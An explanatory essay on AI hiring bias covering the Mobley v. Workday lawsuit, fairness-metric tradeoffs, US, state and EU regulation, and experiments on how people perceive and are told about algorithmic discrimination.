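Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions and that its software assesses applicants by their qualifications, not traits such as race or age (ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*). It has also told HR Dive that it doesn't train its tools to use or identify such traits. If true, this is a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment, but not one of disparate impact. Software without data on applicants' ages can still mark down skills that older people are more likely to list. Mobley's résumé also shows that he graduated from a historically Black college in 1995, which strongly suggests his race and approximate age.

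The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight also measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters.

The court's orders describe Workday's tools as artificial intelligence and machine learning, never as language models. Some of Mobley's applications date from 2017, before OpenAI released its first GPT model. The case is not evidence that language models discriminate, and tests of chatbots can't show what Workday's tools did. But the 2024 ruling on agents depends on the task employers hand over, not on how the software works, so the same reasoning would apply to a vendor that screened applicants with a language model.

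In November, Workday argued that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company said in its filings that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of its AI features and from nearly 500 that had not.

This weakens any argument that a rejection through Workday suggests that its AI was responsible. But it doesn't show that the features are fair, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so one applicant would hardly notice a small rise in her rejections.

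### Why the evidence is hard to get

Without a lawsuit, applicants have no way to find out which employers used Workday's AI features. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) ordered a plan under which people who want to join the lawsuit name the employers they applied to, and an outside administrator checks those names against Workday's list of employers that used the features.

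Workday stores the applications, but its contracts bar it from viewing applicants' confidential data without a court order. Workday says it can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consents. So the vendor knows how the tool works, each employer knows how it used the scores, and the applicant knows only the outcome.

Group membership may not be in the data at all. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they obtained contains no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin had expected graduation years to serve as a substitute. These are imperfect, since some people graduate at 35 and others leave the year out, and errors make a real gap look smaller. Suppose a tool advances 20 percent of younger applicants and 15 percent of older ones, a ratio of 0.75. If the groups are the same size and the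 substitute puts one person in five in the wrong group, the measured rates become:

younger: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 15% = 19%

older: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 20% = 16%

The ratio rises to 0.84, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

Differences between employers can also make a gap appear where there is none. In this example, neither employer treats older applicants worse, but more of them apply to the stricter one.

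| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Employer X, which advances 50% | 400 of 800 | 200 of 400 |
| Employer Y, which advances 10% | 20 of 200 | 60 of 600 |
| Both together | 42% | 26% |

The combined ratio is 0.62. An analyst can avoid the mistake by comparing people who applied for the same job and then combining the results, but this requires detailed records from every employer. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and each decides which features to switch on. Lin has said a common system can have a provable overall effect even if the effect varies between employers. The plaintiffs still have to measure that effect, and Workday says two companies built the three features using different training data, so there may not be a single effect to measure.

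The claims also cover six years, so a test of the current software may show little about what it did in 2021. Researchers have the same problem with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has retired. A plaintiff would need the old version, its settings and the applications it scored.

### Two fair rules that conflict

Even with perfect data, people can disagree about whether a tool is fair. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and 50 from group A and 20 from group B would do it well. A screener recommends 80 percent of the suitable people and 20 percent of the unsuitable people in each group.

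| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people recommended | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable people recommended | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Recommended people who are suitable | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

Equally suitable people have the same chance in both groups, so the tool is fair by one reasonable measure. But its recommendations are much less reliable for group B, which makes it unfair by another. Employers who noticed this might start to ignore recommendations of people from that group.

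Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed how the two measures are connected. If p is the share of a group that is suitable, r is the share of recommended people who are suitable, and t is the share of suitable people whom the tool recommends, then:

share of unsuitable people recommended = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − r) / r] × t

Suppose recommendations are 80 percent reliable in both groups and the tool finds 80 percent of the suitable people in each, so r and t are both 0.8. The formula then gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 percent for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5 percent for group B. An unsuitable person from group A would be four times as likely to be recommended as one from group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The conflict disappears only if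 the groups have the same share of suitable people or the tool makes no mistakes.

Disparate impact claims under US law start with selection rates, not with either of these measures. Here the tool recommends 50 people from group A and 32 from group B, a ratio of 0.64. Making recommendations equally reliable for both groups would lower the ratio to 0.40. The employer could then try to justify the gap by showing that the tool predicts performance. That defence depends on how well performance was measured, and if biased managers decided who counted as suitable, the figure of 20 for group B may be too low.

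The employer can't use a lower cutoff for one group, because the 1991 law that wrote disparate impact into Title VII also bans different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. The employer could look for a more accurate tool, since the conflict shrinks as errors become rarer.

### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which tells federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate impact wherever the law allows. The order argues that disparate impact treats unequal outcomes as near-proof of discrimination, which pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits. Bloomberg Government reports that the EEOC has also deleted the guidance on AI and disparate impact that it had cited in support of Mobley.

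The concern has some basis, because an employer worried about the four-fifths rule can reduce its risk by managing its selection rates instead of improving the test. But the law lets employers keep a practice they can justify, whatever its ratio. AARP, which represents older Americans, has defended disparate impact in a brief in Mobley, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. The case for keeping disparate impact is especially strong for software, because people harmed by a model's unintended bias would have no claim under a law that covers only intentional discrimination.

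In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, a separate law that bans race discrimination by organisations receiving federal money. The department reasoned that Title VI itself covers only intentional discrimination. The Education Department also moved away from disparate impact in July 2026.

None of this ends Mobley's case. A president can't repeal Title VII or the age discrimination law, and private plaintiffs can still sue under both, though without the EEOC's investigators or lawyers. The retreat matters more under Title VI, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under it over disparate impact. Only federal agencies could enforce the disparate-impact regulations against a school that received federal money and used software with an unintended racial bias.

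The administration's order on "woke AI" puts a similar emphasis on intent.

### State and European rules

Several states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally. California has required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which should help future plaintiffs reconstruct what a tool did. Mills reports that a Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

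New York City requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools every year. Employers have to publish selection rates and ratios like those used in the four-fifths rule, but only by sex, race and ethnicity. The audits therefore wouldn't reveal the age bias that Mobley alleges. Penalties run up to $1,500 a day per violation, though Mills notes that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with the city's enforcement.

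In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law that would require employers using high-risk AI to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. The state postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, and as of March, HR Dive still expected it to start in June. In December 2025, Trump singled out the law in another executive order, arguing that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on groups.

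The European Union's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none, or that a legitimate aim justifies the practice. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected engineer asked who had got the job. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she had no right to know. But it also ruled that national courts could count an employer's refusal to give any information as part of the evidence against it, which gives employers a reason to disclose some.

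The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Developers must examine their training data for bias, document how the system works and build it to keep logs. Applicants can ask the employer to explain the software's role in a decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The act also lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias when other data isn't enough. They must protect this data and delete it afterwards, so it may no longer exist if a court later wants to repeat the test.

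## Experiments on explaining bias to the public

A court can order a company to hand over data and hear experts argue about it, but most people have to judge a biased system from a news story, a company's statement or a few answers on their own screen. Psychologists have tested what people conclude from such material, mostly using pictures of faces or invented stories about hiring software. People usually condemn a bias when told about it, but they have more trouble recognising it themselves. Explaining where the bias came from often changes their judgement little, or in an unexpected direction.

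### Biased data and biased results

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether people without technical training can spot bias in the data a system learns from. They made 12 versions of a prototype meant to recognise emotions in faces, and ran three online experiments with 769 people in total. The main question was whether participants thought the system treated every racial group equally.

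In the first experiment, the happy faces in the training data were white and the sad ones Black, so a system could learn to infer mood from skin colour. In the second, all the faces were white. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and compared five sets of pictures. Two sets linked race to emotion, in opposite directions. One set was all white, one was all Black, and in the fifth, race was unrelated to emotion.

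Most participants in all three experiments reported no bias, according to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*. In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than white participants to report bias, but often only when the sad faces in the training data were Black. Training data with only white faces would also make the system worse at reading Black faces, so these participants may have been reacting more to an unflattering portrayal of their own group than to a flaw in the data.

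People did report bias when they saw the system misread Black faces and get white ones right. Chen says that people who see biased performance ignore the training data and judge by the outcome. That makes sense, because the outcome is much easier to interpret. To find the bias in the data, a participant has to notice that race and mood are correlated, know that a model may learn this correlation, and predict the resulting mistakes. But if the system labels a smiling Black man as sad, the participant can see the mistake immediately. Sundar adds that people often trust AI to be neutral.

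The experiments don't show whether people failed to notice that all the sad faces were Black, or noticed but didn't think it would affect the system. In either case, they would have answered that the system treated everyone equally.

People also notice familiar kinds of bias more easily. PsyPost's *People readily spot gender and race bias* describes research in which participants readily saw skewed outcomes as unfair when they involved race or gender, but often overlooked a bias in favour of attractive people.

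The prototype analyzed faces, and it is harder to spot biased data or biased performance with text. People's failure to spot biased data probably carries over to language models, because nobody can look through billions of web pages as they would a page of photographs. Their success in spotting biased performance carries over less well. People can tell from a face whether the system was wrong, but not from a rejection letter or a mild summary of someone's care needs. They would have to see what the model wrote about the same person under another name.

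Labelling text as AI-written doesn't seem to make people more careful. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, knowing that some statements came from AI didn't change people's agreement or make them take longer to decide.

Labels about training data can give people false confidence that a system is fair. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that participants expected more fairness and had more trust when they saw signs of racial diversity among the training examples or the people who labelled them. A company could put such a label on a system whose results nobody had checked.

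The best-tested advice is therefore to show people what a system does rather than the data it learned from. The format may matter less. *GLEaN* (2026) showed people the biases of an image generator using either portraits or a table, and both groups noticed that the generator gave criminals darker skin, among other patterns. For text, the obvious equivalent is to show two chatbot answers side by side, with only the name changed, but it is a conjecture that lay readers would find this as persuasive as seeing a system misread a face.

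### Bias without a culprit

People also judge discrimination by its motive, and software doesn't seem to have one. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies of this effect. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because whoever screened the applications gave women lower ratings. Some read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was an algorithm.

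In the main comparison, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced (59 against 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. The first 240 participants showed no clear gap, so the researchers recruited about 560 more. Adding participants after an unclear result makes a false positive more likely, but the final difference is too large for that to be a good explanation. Five more experiments, some about race or age, also found less outrage at algorithms.

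A company doesn't necessarily face less anger when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. In another study, Bigman and colleagues measured participants' anger at a company before and after they learned of the discrimination. Beforehand, participants were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a human screener (24 against 11). Learning of the discrimination raised anger less at the company with the algorithm, and the final ratings for the two companies were 65 and 60, a difference that could be due to chance.

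Information about the programmers had a larger effect. The table shows average outrage at the same discriminatory behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who discriminated | Outrage |
|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a company known for treating women badly | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with nothing about its makers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a company run by women that treats them well | 4.96 |

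A journalist who wants readers to care can therefore describe the people behind the software. An experiment has tested this approach with an invented story. But the description can mislead readers, who may take a hostile workplace as proof that its programmers caused the bias, or think the bias does less harm to the women the software rejects if the workplace is friendly.

Describing the algorithm as humanlike was less effective. Participants saw more prejudice in the algorithm, but their outrage did not change, perhaps because people are also more forgiving of humanlike machines. The people a bias affects may respond differently. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) found that members of legally protected groups reacted more negatively when an algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as a human would.

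In Bigman and colleagues' last study, which included only men, participants were less willing to hold a company liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had (49 versus 67 out of 100). They were judging a claim of intentional discrimination, so they were right to consider intent. The study doesn't show how a jury would treat a disparate impact claim, which doesn't require intent.

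The researchers don't call the weaker outrage irrational, and it is reasonable to be angrier at malice than at an honest mistake. But many real cases are neither, and none of the eight studies described a developer that knew about a bias and released the product anyway. Readers might well be angrier at that developer than at one that had no warning, so reporting what the company knew, and when, seems like good advice, though it is still untested.

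### Less threatening, but no less action

Weaker outrage would matter most if it made people less willing to act against discrimination. Akay, Kanero and Bagci (2026) looked for this effect in *When AI is sexist*, a study of 337 people in Türkiye and 342 in the United States. Participants read an invented news report about AI systems discriminating against women, about human experts or officials doing so, or about an unrelated subject.

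In both countries, people recognised about as much discrimination in the AI report as in the human one, but considered AI less of a threat to women. In Türkiye, people rated the threat from humans at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and the threat from AI at 4.5. The questions asked whether "artificial intelligence systems" or "industry experts" can harm women, so part of that gap may come from different views people already had of the two before reading the reports.

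Willingness to donate, protest or sign a petition for women's equal treatment did not differ significantly between the groups. This offers limited reassurance, because the reports about human discrimination didn't raise willingness compared with the unrelated report either, so there was no increase that attributing discrimination to AI could have weakened. The Turkish women's willingness was already close to the top of the scale, at 6.0 out of 7, and recent killings of women had been prominent in the Turkish news. Akay and colleagues also measured only what people said they would do.

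Publicising discrimination may backfire. American men who read about human discrimination reported less favourable attitudes towards women than men who read the unrelated report. The AI report had no clear effect of this kind.

### Explaining where the bias came from

A common explanation of bias is that the model learned it from people. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with 716 people in the United States. Everyone read about an algorithm that gave Black applicants lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications. Some also read that algorithms learn from past human decisions, or that they can repeat the biases in those decisions. Separately, half of the participants first read two paragraphs on the history of racial discrimination in hiring.

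On average, none of this changed how fair people thought the algorithm was or how much they trusted it, although those who read the explanations were more likely to agree that algorithms repeat human bias.

One likely reason is that participants already knew from the story that the algorithm was biased, and most had condemned it. An explanation might matter more to someone still deciding whether a system is biased, but nobody tested that here.

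The average also combines two opposite reactions to the history. On a scale from −3 to 3, white participants' rating of how fair the outcomes were fell from −1.32 to −1.59 after they read it. Among all other participants, the rating rose from −1.56 to −1.17. The shifts are small and the ratings stayed negative, but it is striking that a reminder of racism made members of minorities more favourable to a racist algorithm. Only 127 of the 344 minority participants said they were Black, though the researchers found consistent results with finer categories.

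Lima and colleagues suggest that the history drew attention to human recruiters, which made the algorithm look better by comparison. A much larger YouGov survey, described in the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, supports this. YouGov asked 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination from AI and from human recruiters in public-sector hiring. Half answered about AI first and half about humans first. Those who answered about humans first saw AI as less problematic, and those who answered about AI first became more critical of humans.

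A writer who opens with "people are biased, and the model learned from people" may make the model look better without giving any evidence about it. An employer choosing between software and recruiters still needs to know how both perform, so the fairest approach is probably to give measured results for each on the same task. This is a conjecture about communication, although the order effect behind it is well tested.

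Better education is the most common recommendation. The professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) called AI literacy essential to fairness, but interviews can't show that teaching it works. Bigman and colleagues found that, among 155 Norwegian technology workers, those who said they knew more about AI had a larger gap between their outrage at a person and their outrage at an algorithm. This is a reason to doubt that education would help, although a correlation with self-reported knowledge doesn't show that a course would have the same effect. The finding also makes it unlikely that people are calmer about algorithms only because they don't understand them.

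### When people disagree about what is fair

Some readers will fully understand a gap between groups and not object to it. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025), 1,193 people judged algorithms for hiring or for bail. People of all political leanings and identities liked algorithms that treated every group alike and condemned those that favoured historically privileged groups.

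Participants disagreed about algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups. For hiring, liberals rated such an algorithm as highly as the neutral one, while conservatives rated it as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. For bail, opinions differed between racial groups. Much of the disagreement arose from different views about who, if anyone, was marginalised. Reading that the field was unjust didn't change participants' opinions.

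This affects how people will react to the hiring results for newer models, several of which slightly favored Black-sounding or female names. Some readers will call that discrimination and others a modest correction. As one ChatGPT user put it in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), "unfair to me may be fair to you." A clearer explanation of the statistics won't settle that disagreement.

Involving the public also helps to find biases that experts didn't look for. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) cites research showing that ordinary users can discover harms that audits miss, but that they often disagree and rely on their own informal theories of how the software works. In *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, algorithmic unfairness was new to most of the 44 participants, who came from marginalised groups in the United States,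 but learning about it upset them, and they connected it with racial and economic injustice.

Some researchers want the public to help choose the fairness measure a system has to meet. People would first need to understand the options. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier researchers had built tools for this purpose without testing whether people understood the measures.

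### One gap in three wordings

Even the description of a single result involves choices. GPT-3.5-turbo, the 2023 model in the hiring audit described earlier, approved white-named applicants about two percentage points more often than identical Black-named ones. A newspaper could accurately report this in at least three ways:

1. The model approved 92 of every 100 applicants with white-sounding names and 90 of every 100 with Black-sounding names, though their applications were otherwise the same.
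2. Having a Black-sounding name raised an applicant's risk of rejection by about a quarter.
3. Of every 1,000 applicants with Black-sounding names, the model turned down about 40 whom it would have approved under a white-sounding name. It approved about 18 whom it would have turned down under one.

The first version gives both rates, so a careful reader can work out the rest, but 92 and 90 look almost the same. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) suggests that people perceive bias according to something like Weber's law, which says that how noticeable a difference is depends on its size relative to the things compared. If so, "8 rejections against 10" would make more of an impression than "92 approvals against 90", although both describe the same gap. The paper doesn't test this conjecture on people.

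"About a quarter" conveys what the gap means to the people it affects, but it leaves out the starting point. It could describe a rise from 8 to 10 rejections in 100 or from 40 to 50, and a hurried reader might think the model rejected a quarter of Black applicants. If the rise was from 8 to 10, the company could say just as accurately that a Black-sounding name lowered the chance of approval by only about 2 percent, and a reader who saw both figures might reasonably conclude that someone was lying.

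The third version includes the comparison that an applicant never sees. It also shows that the name changes the odds but doesn't decide every case, since the model would have rejected about 60 of the 1,000 applicants under either name. But it is long, and it requires a paired test, which is rarely possible for an employer's past decisions. It is also easy to misuse, because dropping its second sentence would make the net loss look like 40 applicants instead of about 21.

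All three leave out who was responsible and that the newer models in the same audit didn't share this gap. A fair report would have to include both.

For a general audience, the first version followed by the third is probably best, but none of these studies compared the wordings. Researchers could compare them cheaply by giving each version to a random group of readers, then asking how many applicants in 1,000 lost an interview because of their name, and whether the employer should keep using the model. The first question would test whether readers understood the gap, and the second whether they thought it mattered.
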